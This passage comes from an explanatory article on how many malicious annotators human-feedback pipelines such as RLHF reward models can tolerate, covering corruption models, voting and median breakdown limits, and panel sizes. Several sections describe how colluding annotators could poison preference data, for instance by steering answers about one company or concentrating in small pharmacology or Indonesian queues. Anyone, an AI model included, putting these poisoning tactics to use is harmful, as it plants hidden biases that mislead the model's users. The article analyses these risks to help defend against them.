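# How many malicious annotators human feedback can tolerate

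## Annotator pools, kinds of annotator and what counts as failure

In machine learning, human feedback means people's judgments of data or of an AI model's outputs, which developers use to train or test a model. The people who give these judgments, for pay or as volunteers, are called annotators. They may label an item with a category (spam or not spam), rate it on a scale, or make a preference comparison, which means picking the better of two outputs. Much of the feedback used to develop current chatbots consists of preference comparisons.

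The requester, who commissions the work, draws annotators from a pool (everyone who may receive work on the project) and usually sends each item to a panel of a few of them. An aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or an average, then combines the panel's answers into one. The rule can tolerate some bad answers but fails if there are enough of them. For many rules, mathematicians can calculate how many malicious annotators it takes to make the rule fail. That number means little unless we also know what those annotators can do, what counts as failure and, if it is a percentage, what it is a percentage of.

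### From a comparison to a trained model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, represent a comparison as a prompt x, two candidate responses y₁ and y₂, and a label Z, which is 1 if the annotator prefers y₁ and 0 if not. The standard way to use such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on examples of good answers. That model then writes several responses to each prompt, people compare them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

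The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

The probability that an annotator chooses the higher-scored of two responses depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a gap of one gives the higher-scored response about 73%, and a gap of two gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model also scores responses that no human compared, so a false label can distort the scores of responses very different from the pair it was attached to.

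Some developers skip the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a one-stage alternative, Direct Preference Optimization, which uses the same pairs to adjust the language model directly, so annotators still influence it. Developers may also repeat the process. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic gave its crowdworkers updated models roughly every week for about five weeks. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a tighter loop, in which the latest reward model ranks the responses and human annotators start from its ranking. In such a loop, a reward model skewed by malicious annotators could in principle influence the honest ones too.

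### Who the annotators are

The Anthropic team recruited from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace for small online tasks, and from the freelancing site Upwork. It spot-checked workers' writing, but not their choices, to decide whom to keep, and later found that its own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI after a screening test. These contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

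More recent pools can be far larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 items, each annotated by three to five people. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science items and work experience in software engineering for coding items. Credentialed experts are among the most expensive annotators. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the vendor Surge AI recruited specialists in 30 college-level subjects at $250 an hour.

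Some annotators are ordinary users rather than recruited workers. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) treats this practice as a cheap source of comparisons with almost no quality control. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports experiments with reward models, some of them trained on 155,577 public votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots.

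Two people can legitimately prefer different answers to the same question, so low agreement in a pool is not evidence of bad faith. For this reason, Liu and colleagues regard quality control for preferences as a different problem from ordinary labelling, where a photograph of a cat has a correct label. They also cite reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets. A few percent of deliberately false answers would be hard to see amid that much noise.

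### Four kinds of annotator

Researchers classify annotators in slightly different ways. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) separates spammers, who answer at random without effort, from adversaries, who give wrong answers on purpose. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) treats intention and skill separately. A simple adversary in its model has to know the right answer to avoid it, so on questions beyond their ability they guess and are sometimes right.

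Four kinds of annotator matter for feedback: honest, careless, self-interested and malicious. Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Response A is long and friendly and says yes. Response B, the better answer, is two lines long, warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and suggests asking a pharmacist.

An honest annotator reads both answers and reports their real judgment, which will usually be B. An honest annotator who has never heard of the interaction may pick A. The chance that an honest annotator gets an item right is their honest accuracy, p. A careless annotator clicks without regard to the content and picks B half the time. A self-interested annotator wants the most pay for the least work. They may pick A because long answers tend to win on this project, but would look the matter up if they suspected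 a check. A malicious annotator chooses answers to damage or steer the result. One who wants the model to give dangerous medical advice picks A. One who wants it to flatter a certain company's products gains nothing from this item, so they take care to pick B to keep a clean record.

So any of the four kinds of annotator might pick either A or B. This is what makes a mixed-trust pool difficult. Such a pool contains all four kinds, and the requester cannot tell them apart in advance.

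Requesters usually test annotators by mixing gold questions, which are items with known answers, into the ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a self-interested annotator who weighs pay against effort. The company cannot see the effort, so it pays a base wage and adds a bonus if the answers to the gold questions pass a statistical test. According to the analysis, a good gold question should have a highly certain answer and look like the normal items. In an experiment on the survey platform Prolific, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the traditional attention check, which instructs people to tick a particular box.

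Gold questions catch annotators who are careless or lack the necessary knowledge, but a malicious annotator who works carefully, knows the answers and lies only on selected items will pass them. Cai and Li note that gold questions also don't work with ordinary users, because the users write the prompts and the platform cannot insert its own.

### What a bad annotator is able to do

Every numerical limit on malicious annotators depends on a corruption model, a description of what can go wrong with the answers. Three such models matter for feedback.

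The mildest kind of failure is random label flips. Suppose an honest label is right with probability p, and each label is then flipped at random with probability q. The developer receives a right label with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is 0.70 when p = 0.75 and q = 0.1. The flips shrink the lead of right labels over wrong ones by the factor 1 − 2q, in this case from 50 percentage points to 40. The lead stays positive as long as q is below one half, so collecting more labels can make up for the loss. Careless annotators fit this model if they guess at random, because they are right half the time. A pool with 20% such annotators behaves like a pool with q = 0.1.

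In the second model, a fixed fraction of annotators may answer in any way they like. The model comes from distributed computing, where such participants are called "Byzantine". Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, consider n workers (computers, in their case) that train a model together. At least (1 − δ)n of them follow instructions, while the rest may send arbitrary messages and know everything the good workers have computed. The set of bad workers stays the same from round to round, so a rule that uses data from earlier rounds can identify which workers to distrust. They show that if a different fraction could turn bad in each round, no algorithm would converge on the right answer. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes a weaker attacker, who sees the items but not the honest annotators' responses, which is probably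 closer to what a real crowdworker can see.

The third model is strong contamination. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines it as an adversary who inspects all n samples in the finished dataset and replaces up to εn of them with any values, where ε is below one half. An insider at a vendor who can edit the file before delivery would fit this definition.

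This third attacker is the strongest because they can also carry out the weaker attacks. Someone who may rewrite any 5% of the labels can rewrite those of a fixed 5% of equally busy annotators, or flip 5% at random. They can also look at the labels first and target items where the panel split three to two, since changes there have the most effect. In the classic weaker model, introduced by the statistician Peter Huber, bad points come from a separate source that doesn't depend on the good ones. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that Huber's adversary is weaker because it can't see the sample before choosing the bad points, and because it can only add bad points, not remove good ones.

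How much an attacker gains from seeing more depends on the task. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that the attacker gains almost nothing when the task is to decide between two hypotheses, whereas *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) reports sharp separations when the task is to test a mean. In either case, a guarantee against the strongest attacker also holds against weaker ones, but a guarantee against random flips need not hold against annotators who choose their false answers deliberately.

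Deliberate corruption also differs from random flips in that more data does not remove its effect. Diakonikolas and Kane show that an error proportional to the corrupted fraction ε can remain however large the sample, because the attacker can make the data look the same under two different truths. Suppose, for example, that 5% of voters are malicious and 49.4% of all votes favour response A. If every malicious vote went against A, 52% of honest voters support it. If every malicious vote went for A, only 46.7% do. Even with ten million more votes in the same proportions, we could not tell whether most honest voters favour A.

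The annotators discussed so far control only their answers. Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote the prompts, so a malicious one would control the items as well as the answers. This is similar to the "nasty noise" model, in which the adversary corrupts both samples and labels.

### Three ways to fail

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest corrupted fraction of the data that can push its output arbitrarily far from the truth. An ordinary average of unbounded numbers has the lowest possible breakdown point, because one corrupted value is enough. With N good observations, the breakdown point is 1/(N + 1), as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) shows.

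Votes and ratings are bounded, so no number of false ratings can push a five-point average to infinity. For them, the useful definition of breakdown is the smallest fraction of false ratings that reverses the answer. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) offers a graded version, the smallest fraction of observations an attacker must change to move the result by a set amount. For example, in a set of 100 ratings from one to five with at least 13 fives, changing a five to a one lowers the average by 0.04, so lowering it by half a point takes 13 changes, or 13% of the ratings. The graded version is often more informative because, as Karimireddy and colleagues complain, a high classical breakdown point guarantees a bounded output but not necessarily a good one.

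The number of malicious annotators that can be tolerated also depends on what counts as failure. The smallest failure is a wrong result on one item. If a panel of five honest annotators splits three to two, changing one vote (20%) reverses the majority decision. If they are unanimous, it takes three (60%).

A larger failure reverses the whole estimate, so that the worse of two models ranks first or a reward model generally gives worse responses higher scores. Breakdown points usually describe this kind of failure, and the familiar limit of one half for a majority vote is an example.

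Failure can also mean that the trained model acquires one behaviour the attacker wanted while its average quality stays normal. Suppose 200 of 100,000 comparisons mention a particular company, and an attacker controls the labels on all 200. Accuracy over the whole dataset can fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice, yet everything the reward model learns about that company comes from the attacker. A breakdown point for average quality gives no protection against this. Karimireddy and colleagues treat such backdoor attacks as a separate problem that their guarantees don't cover.

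### Five percent of what?

Researchers do not always count the same thing when they calculate ε, the malicious fraction. For example, a project might have 2,000 items with five labels each, or 10,000 labels in all, with the work divided evenly among the accounts.

| "5% malicious" counts | Number | What it can amount to |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 100 | 500 labels with one account each; about 1,740 labels (17%) if each of the five runs four accounts |
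| Accounts | 5 of 100 | 500 labels, possibly all from one person |
| Labels | 500 of 10,000 | If the attacker picks which labels: 166 unanimous items reversed (8%), or up to 500 items that stood at three to two (25%) |
| Items | 100 of 2,000 wrong | As few as 100 altered labels (1%) if all were close; 300 (3%) if all were unanimous |

If the requester can verify identities, the share of malicious accounts matches the share of malicious people, and Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance for this reason. When each item gets only one judgment, 5% of the labels is also 5% of the items, and no other annotators can outvote a malicious one. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset with four judgments per comparison, two from experts and two from crowdworkers out of a pool of 227, but keeps only one of the four at random for training to imitate typical RLHF data collection.

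Annotators in real pools also do very unequal amounts of work. In the Anthropic project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. One malicious person among those 20 would alone have supplied close to 5% of the labels. In NVIDIA's pool of 6,400, it would have taken about 320 people to reach 5% if everyone had done the same amount of work.

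## How many malicious votes a majority or a median can absorb

Suppose a very large panel votes on which of two responses is better, and one really is better. A fraction ε of the panel is malicious and a fraction s is careless. Everyone else is honest and picks the better response with probability p. In the worst case, the malicious annotators know which response is better and all vote for the other one.

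In a large panel the vote shares settle close to their expected values. The better response gets the honest votes that are right and half of the careless ones:

(1 − ε − s)p + s/2.

The worse response gets the honest mistakes, the other half of the careless votes and all the malicious ones:

(1 − ε − s)(1 − p) + s/2 + ε.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the careless votes. The majority is right when

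(1 − ε − s)(2p − 1) > ε,

which means that the honest annotators' lead has to exceed the number of malicious votes. Solving for ε gives the limit (1 − s)(1 − 1/(2p)).

| Honest accuracy (p) | Limit with no careless annotators | With 10% careless | With 30% careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| 90% | 44% | 40% | 31% |
| 75% | 33% | 30% | 23% |
| 63% | 21% | 19% | 14% |
| 55% | 9% | 8% | 6% |

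The familiar limit of one half holds only if honest annotators never make mistakes. At 75% accuracy, four honest annotators cast three right votes and one wrong one on average, a lead of two. Two malicious annotators cancel that lead, so the limit falls to two in six, or one third.

The 63% row uses the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers, which would be the crowdworkers' accuracy if the researchers were always right. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors implies an accuracy above 73%, and so a higher limit, because either person in a pair can err. Two independent annotators with accuracy p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 73% agreement corresponds to p of about 0.84 and a limit of about 40%. Both calculations treat every difference of taste as a mistake, so they are only rough guides.

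For preference comparisons, the limit also follows from the Bradley–Terry model. If the better response scores higher by Δ, the limit with no careless annotators is (1 − e^(−Δ))/2. This is 43% when Δ is 2, 32% when Δ is 1, and 9% when Δ is 0.2.

### What the inequality takes for granted

Without malicious annotators, the inequality reduces to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls that last conclusion untenable for real groups, because voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances, and therefore mistakes. Secret ballots don't prevent these shared mistakes. On an item with a misleading feature, such as the long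 and friendly answer about ibuprofen, most honest annotators may be wrong. Then p is below one half on that item, and a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely.

So the p in the inequality is the accuracy on a particular item, and an average over many items can mislead. Suppose honest annotators are right 90% of the time on the easy half of the items and 60% on the hard half. The limit on malicious annotators is then 44% for the easy items and 17% for the hard ones, while the average accuracy of 75% would suggest a limit of 33% for all of them. If 30% of the pool is malicious, the majority is still right on the easy items, but the attackers reverse all the hard ones.

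The "very large" number of votes required can be more than any requester would pay for. If honest accuracy is 75% and 30% of the pool is malicious, just below the limit, each vote drawn at random from the pool is right with probability 0.525. The majority then needs about 1,100 votes on a single item to be right 95% of the time.

Careless annotators alone can never reverse a large vote, because their votes, like random label flips, shrink the honest lead but never turn it negative. The same is true of annotators who always click on the left-hand response, provided the requester shuffles the order. But if 80% of annotators are careless and the honest ones are 75% accurate, the lead falls from 50 percentage points to 10, and the requester needs roughly 30 times as many votes for the same confidence. Careless annotators also make an attack easier, because they take the place of honest ones whose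 votes would have counted against it.

### Attackers who don't know the answer

The table also assumes that malicious annotators know the right answer. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, study attackers who don't. In their model, sensors report to a central computer whether a signal is present, and an attacker controls a fraction ε of them. The attacker's sensors are no more accurate than the honest ones, so the attacker can do no worse than reverse their readings. If malicious annotators are limited in the same way, the lead of right votes over wrong ones becomes (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1), which stays positive until ε reaches one half, whatever the value of p. Kailkhura and colleagues prove that one half is also the smallest fraction that can make the reports useless, so that the computer could do just as well by ignoring them. *A Game-Theoretic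 Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the same limit for large networks.

They also find that attackers who control more than half of the sensors shouldn't always lie. If 60% of reports were always false, anyone who knew this could reverse the majority to get the right answer. Each compromised sensor does the most damage by reversing its reading with probability 1/(2ε), or about 83% of the time when ε is 0.6. The two totals are then equal on average whether or not there is a signal.

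For feedback, the lower limit of 1 − 1/(2p) is usually the safer one to use. Annotators who want the model to praise a certain company don't need to know which response is better, only which one praises the company. Whenever that response is the worse one, the whole coalition votes for it, just as it would if its members knew the right answer and deliberately voted against it. A saboteur who wants to corrupt answers about organic chemistry, by contrast, may well not know the right ones, and then the limit is closer to one half.

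### Why no rule gets past one half

When half the annotators are malicious, no rule for combining votes, including the majority vote, can always identify the better response. Suppose that 50 of 100 annotators are honest and never mistaken, and the other 50 are malicious. One group of 50 says that response A is better, and the other says that B is. Whichever group is right is the honest one, but the requester has the same file whether A or B is better. Any rule must therefore give the same output in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

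Labeling more items does not help, because the malicious group can answer every item as honest people would if the opposite were true, and can add a believable number of mistakes. Only information from outside the answers can break the tie, such as a few items that the requester has judged personally.

When honest annotators make mistakes, fewer attackers are needed to tie the vote on a single item. Suppose there are 900 annotators, 300 of them malicious, and honest accuracy is 75%. The 600 honest annotators cast about 450 votes for the better response and 150 for the worse one. The 300 malicious votes bring the totals to about 450 each. The totals would be the same if the other response were better, so no rule that uses only the totals can recover the truth. For one item, then, no such rule can tolerate a larger share of attackers than majority vote does. A requester who follows the same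 annotators across many items has more information to use.

Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, describe a milder version of the problem, without malice. They use Condorcet's theorem in reverse, to infer the voters' accuracy from the result. If 60% of a large electorate supports a proposition, the average voter is right either 60% or 40% of the time, and we can't tell which from the vote alone. If some voters are malicious and the honest ones are right 80% of the time, a 60–40 result could mean that 25% of voters are malicious and the majority is right, or that 50% are malicious and the majority is wrong.

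### Means, trimmed means and medians

Ratings need a different rule, and the obvious one is the average. A single false score can move the average arbitrarily far only if scores are unbounded. Even on a five-point scale, though, a small malicious minority can reverse a comparison, because malicious raters can use the full width of the scale while honest raters mostly disagree by a point or so. Suppose honest annotators rate response A half a point higher than response B on average, and malicious annotators, who make up a share ε of the total, give A one point and B five. The order reverses once 4ε exceeds 0.5(1 − ε), which happens at just over 11%. In general, an honest gap of g points on this scale survives until the malicious share reaches g/(4 + g).

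To compute a trimmed mean, the requester sorts the scores, drops the k lowest and the k highest, and averages the rest. If at most k scores are malicious, every score that remains lies within the range of the honest ones, because a malicious score below all the honest scores would be among the k lowest. If more than k annotators are malicious and all push the same way, some of their scores remain, and on an unbounded scale a single one can move the average arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is therefore roughly the fraction trimmed from each end, which can approach but not exceed one half.

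The median is the score left after the requester trims almost all the others from both ends. Its breakdown point is one half, so it stays within the range of honest scores as long as honest annotators are in the majority. But that range can be wide, and malicious annotators can shift the median within it even when they are well short of half. Suppose 20% of annotators are malicious and all give very high scores. Half of all scores fall below the median, and all of those are honest. Since honest scores make up 80% of the list, the median is at the 62.5th percentile of the honest scores (0.5/0.8).

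| Malicious share, all scoring high | Honest percentile where the median lands | Shift in standard deviations, if honest scores follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 55.6 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 71.4 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 83.3 | 0.97 |
| 49% | 98.0 | 2.06 |

For example, eight honest annotators might rate a response 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 74, 77 and 80 out of 100, an average of 71. If two malicious annotators give zero, the average of all ten scores falls to 56.8. Dropping the two highest and two lowest scores before averaging gives 68.5, and the median of all ten is 69. Both results are much closer to 71, but they still fall short because offsetting the two false zeros removes the two highest honest scores, and the honest scores that remain are lower on average.

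The median can also be a poor summary when nobody is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and collecting more data doesn't remove the difference. In another of their examples, values are +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean is zero, but the median of an odd number of values is always +1 or −1. They also ran an experiment with images of handwritten digits in which one digit made up half of the data, a second made up a quarter, and the others were rarer still. Models trained with rules related to the median learned the two common digits but not the other eight.

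Ratings of controversial responses can look like the +1 and −1 example. If 52% of honest annotators give a response five points and 48% give it one, the honest median is five. If 4% of the pool is malicious and gives it one point, the median drops to one, while the mean only falls from 3.08 to 3.00. A median of polarised ratings behaves like a majority vote, so when the vote is close, a small share of malicious ratings can move it from one end of the scale to the other. Its breakdown point is still one half, because a score of one is within the range of honest ratings.

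Malicious annotators also don't have to give extreme scores. Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks on distributed training in which bad participants hide small errors within the normal spread of the good ones. The harm is slight in a single round but adds up over many. They prove that any rule that ignores who sent which value in the past, including the median and the trimmed mean, is left with an error that is larger when more participants are malicious or when honest values are more spread out. An annotator who always marks one company's responses half a point too low would be hard to trim away, and the requester would have to look at their whole record to catch them.

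### Where the one-third limit comes from

Computer scientists often give a different limit, one third, for Byzantine agreement. In this problem, a group of computers has to agree on a value by exchanging messages, with no central coordinator. If f of the computers are faulty, agreement is possible only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members.

Three computers are too few to tolerate even one fault. Suppose the first sends an instruction to the other two, which then compare what they received. The second received "attack", but the third reports "retreat". The second can't tell whether the first sent two different instructions or the third is misreporting the one it got. The third may be equally unsure about the second, so the two can end up acting on different instructions. A faulty computer can send different messages to different recipients, which a voter normally can't do. If the computers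 can sign their messages with signatures that no one can forge, they can detect the false message, and the one-third limit no longer applies.

The one-third limit also applies to networks where messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. If f of the n computers are faulty, the others must act after n − f replies, because the faulty ones may never answer. But the missing replies may be from honest computers that are slow, so f of the replies received may be false. The n − 2f honest replies then outnumber the false ones only if n is greater than 3f.

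Neither difficulty applies to a requester who collects all the answers in one place. Each annotator submits one answer per item to a single recipient, so no annotator can give different answers to different recipients. The requester can also see who has not answered and wait, or send the item to someone else. The limit on the malicious share is therefore 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the accuracy of honest annotators, and it rises to one half when they are perfect. It equals one third at 75% accuracy only by coincidence.

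### The best rule when honest errors are shared

The inequality assumes that honest annotators err independently. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, n experts answer a yes-or-no question, and up to k of them are adversaries who know the correct answer, see everyone's reports and collude. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way, and the designer of the aggregation rule doesn't know how.

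Guo and Kong judge a rule by its regret, which is its expected error minus the error of an ideal observer who receives the honest reports and knows exactly how they are correlated. The best rule has the smallest worst-case regret over all possible correlations and adversarial strategies. When the error is the absolute distance between the forecast and the truth, they prove that the best rule is the trimmed mean. With 100 annotators, at most 10 of them malicious, and 70 votes for yes, the requester discards 10 votes from each side and forecasts a 75% probability of yes (60/80). If the requester needs a decision instead of a probability, the best rule is to follow one of the remaining 80 votes, chosen at random.

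If 70 annotators vote yes and 30 vote no, the majority vote is yes. That would be right if their errors were independent, since a 70 to 30 split would then be overwhelming evidence. The trimmed mean gives a more cautious answer because the 70 might have made the same mistake.

The proof holds up to a certain malicious share, which depends on how likely each answer is beforehand and how accurate the experts are. If yes and no are equally likely and experts are equally accurate on both, the bound simplifies to 1 − 1/(2p), the same limit as for the majority vote. Writing γ for the malicious share k/n, the regret in this case is

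(1 − γ)(1 − p)/(1 − 2γ).

When honest experts are 90% accurate, the error rate is about 11% if a tenth of the experts are malicious, 13% at a fifth, 18% at three tenths and 30% at four tenths. At the limit of 44% malicious experts, it is exactly 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Beyond the limit, the best rule ignores the experts and always gives the same answer.

The number of experts does not appear in the formula, so hiring a thousand more would not reduce the regret. Even with very few adversaries, it stays close to 10%, the error rate of a single honest expert. In Condorcet's theorem, by contrast, adding voters drives the error toward zero. The two results differ only because they make different assumptions about correlation. Real annotators presumably fall in between, and where they fall matters as much as the malicious share.

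The rule also requires a value for k, which in practice the requester has to guess. Guo and Kong find that the regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the guess. They also show that if the penalty is the squared error and the requester doesn't know how accurate the experts are, the best forecast ignores the reports, even if no one is malicious.

One experiment used 100 image classifiers, each trained on a different part of a photo collection, to judge whether pictures belonged to a certain class, such as cats. Adversaries were then added, and in the harsher version they always opposed the honest majority. Majority voting and the randomised trimmed rule both reached about 96% accuracy, close to the 98% of a single model trained on all the data. Plain averaging got much worse as the number of adversaries grew. The individual classifiers were right about 85% to 90% of the time, which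 is high compared with annotators' agreement on chatbot responses, so the experiment is weak evidence about harder judgments.

Having more than two options can help or hurt. If there are four options and honest mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, attackers have to supply most of the votes for any wrong option they want to win. At 75% accuracy, they need 40% of all votes to tie a wrong option with the right one, compared with 33% when there are two options. But if the honest mistakes all fall on the same wrong option, the limit is 33% again. Guo and Kong make no assumption about where the mistakes fall. With four equally likely options and 75% accuracy, their proof that trimming is optimal covers malicious shares only up to about 11%.

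### Close votes

As p approaches one half, the limit 1 − 1/(2p) approaches zero. At exactly one half, honest annotators favor neither response on average, and only a chance lead protects the result. Suppose 10,000 honest annotators are each equally likely to choose either of two responses. One response will usually end up ahead, typically by around 100 votes, the square root of 10,000. A coalition of 10 will hardly ever change the result. A coalition of 100 voting together gets the result it wants about 84% of the time, and a coalition of 200, only 2% of the voters, does so about 98% of the time. With a million honest annotators, the typical lead is 1,000 votes, so a coalition of 0.1% has the same effect as a coalition of 1% among 10,000.

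Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) prove a general version of this in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*. Their result covers scoring rules, in which a voter ranks several candidates and awards points by position, for example 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four chatbot responses. Suppose there are n honest voters and their votes are independent. If the coalition is much smaller than √n, the probability that it can change the winner goes to zero as n grows. If the coalition is much larger than √n but still a vanishing share of the electorate, it can almost certainly choose the winner when two or more candidates tie for the highest expected score from honest votes, but it almost certainly can't stop a single leader from winning.

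*Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) extends the analysis to nearly all common voting rules. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) covers coalitions of c√n voters, which fall between the two cases, and shows that their chance of success rises gradually with c. It assumes that honest voters are independent and alike and that every candidate has a real chance of winning, which rules out elections with a clear favourite. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) finds the same gradual rise in experiments with a system that eliminates candidates one by one. In these experiments, a coalition of about √n voters could make a randomly chosen candidate win roughly half of the time.

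Even a small preference among honest annotators considerably increases the number of malicious votes needed to overturn the majority. If honest annotators favour the better response by 52% to 48%, their expected lead among 10,000 honest votes is 400, and a coalition of 100 will almost always fail. It would need about 400 members, or 3.8% of all voters, which matches 1 − 1/(2p) for p = 0.52. This percentage stays the same as the electorate grows, whereas the square root becomes a smaller share of it.

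## How the malicious share of a pool becomes a share of the votes on an item

Malicious annotators can outvote the honest ones on particular items even when their share of the pool is well below the limit of 1 − 1/(2p). The limit applies to a large panel that represents the pool, but real panels often have only three to five members, and the requester doesn't always choose them at random.

This example uses a pool of 200 annotators, 10 of whom (5%) are malicious. The project has 3,000 items, and three annotators vote on each, with the majority deciding. If the work is split evenly, each annotator judges 45 items. We assume for now that honest annotators never make mistakes, and that malicious ones know the right answers and always vote for the wrong ones.

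### Small panels

If the requester picks each panel at random, the malicious annotators win an item when they happen to get at least two of its three seats. In a large pool with malicious share ε, the probability of this is

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

The first term is the chance that malicious annotators get exactly two of the three seats, and the second is the chance that they get all three. The same reasoning works for other panel sizes.

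| Malicious share of the pool | Wrong items with one label each | Panel of three | Panel of five | Panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

In the example, the attackers reverse about 20 of the 3,000 items. If they made up 30% of the pool, they would reverse more than a fifth of the items, although a very large panel of perfect annotators would tolerate any malicious share below 50%.

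Honest mistakes make small panels much less useful against an attack. If honest annotators are 75% accurate, a panel of three is wrong on 15.6% of items when nobody is malicious and on 20.0% when 5% of the pool is malicious. The attackers therefore add 4.4 percentage points of error, compared with 3.75 when each item gets only one label. The panel still makes fewer mistakes overall than a single annotator (20% compared with 29%), but that improvement comes entirely from correcting honest errors. When a panel has one malicious member, it gives the wrong answer whenever at least one of the two honest members is wrong, which happens 44% of the time. Even a panel of nine only reduces the attackers' contribution to 3.5 points.

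### Unequal workloads

If each of the 10 malicious annotators labels four times as many items as each honest one, they supply 40 labels for every 190 honest ones, or 17% of the total, and have a majority on roughly 7.5% of three-person panels. Their share of the labels grows by a factor of 3.5, but the number of items they reverse grows by a factor of about 11, from 20 to around 225, because their chance of getting two seats on a panel is roughly proportional to the square of their share.

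In real projects, some annotators do far more than four times the normal workload. For *Crowdsourcing Airway Annotations in Chest Computed Tomography Images* (2020), 577 workers produced 20,520 outlines of airways in medical scans. One of them produced 2,313, which is 11% of the total and 65 times the average. A few of the busiest workers also tended to submit more invalid results than valid ones. For *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled comments on Icelandic blogs. They gave 113.7 labels each on average, but the median was 27.5, so the less active half supplied at most 12% of the labels.

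The same is true when annotators write the data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked at three well-known datasets for testing language understanding. In one, a single person out of 84 wrote 24% of the questions. In another, five people out of 132 wrote about 70%. Even in the largest, which had over 400,000 examples from 380 people, the top five wrote 22%.

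They also found that a model trained on such data learns the habits of the annotators who contributed most. A language model could often identify, from the text alone, which of the most productive annotators had written a question. Accuracy on one dataset dropped by up to 23 percentage points when they tested models on questions by annotators whose work was not in the training data. As far as we know, none of these annotators was trying to influence the model.

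The obvious remedy is to limit how many tasks each person may do. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) proposes such a limit, but notes that the requester then has to recruit more people and may wait much longer, because a few eager workers can no longer complete enormous numbers of tasks. In the example, equal workloads would bring the attackers' share of the labels back to 5%, unless one person can hold several accounts.

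### Specialist queues

Many projects reserve some items for annotators with a particular qualification. For those items, the pool is only the annotators who have it. Suppose only 12 of the 200 annotators may judge questions about pharmacology, and three of the 12 are malicious. Of the 220 possible panels of three, 28 have a malicious majority, so the attackers win 12.7% of the pharmacology items. With panels of five, they win 4.5% (36 of 792 possible panels). If all 12 judged every item, the honest annotators would always win nine votes to three.

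A random selection of 12 annotators from the pool would include three or more of the 10 malicious ones less than 2% of the time. But people who want to corrupt answers about drugs have a strong reason to apply for the pharmacology queue, and a requester who knows only that 5% of the pool is malicious will not notice that they are concentrated there.

These queues can be small even in a large project. In the NVIDIA dataset that Wang and colleagues describe, 8,063 items were in 13 languages other than English. Indonesian accounted for 2.1% of those, or about 170 items, and only people fluent in Indonesian could judge them. An attacker targeting a model's behavior in Indonesian would need to outvote only those people.

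### Annotators who choose their own items

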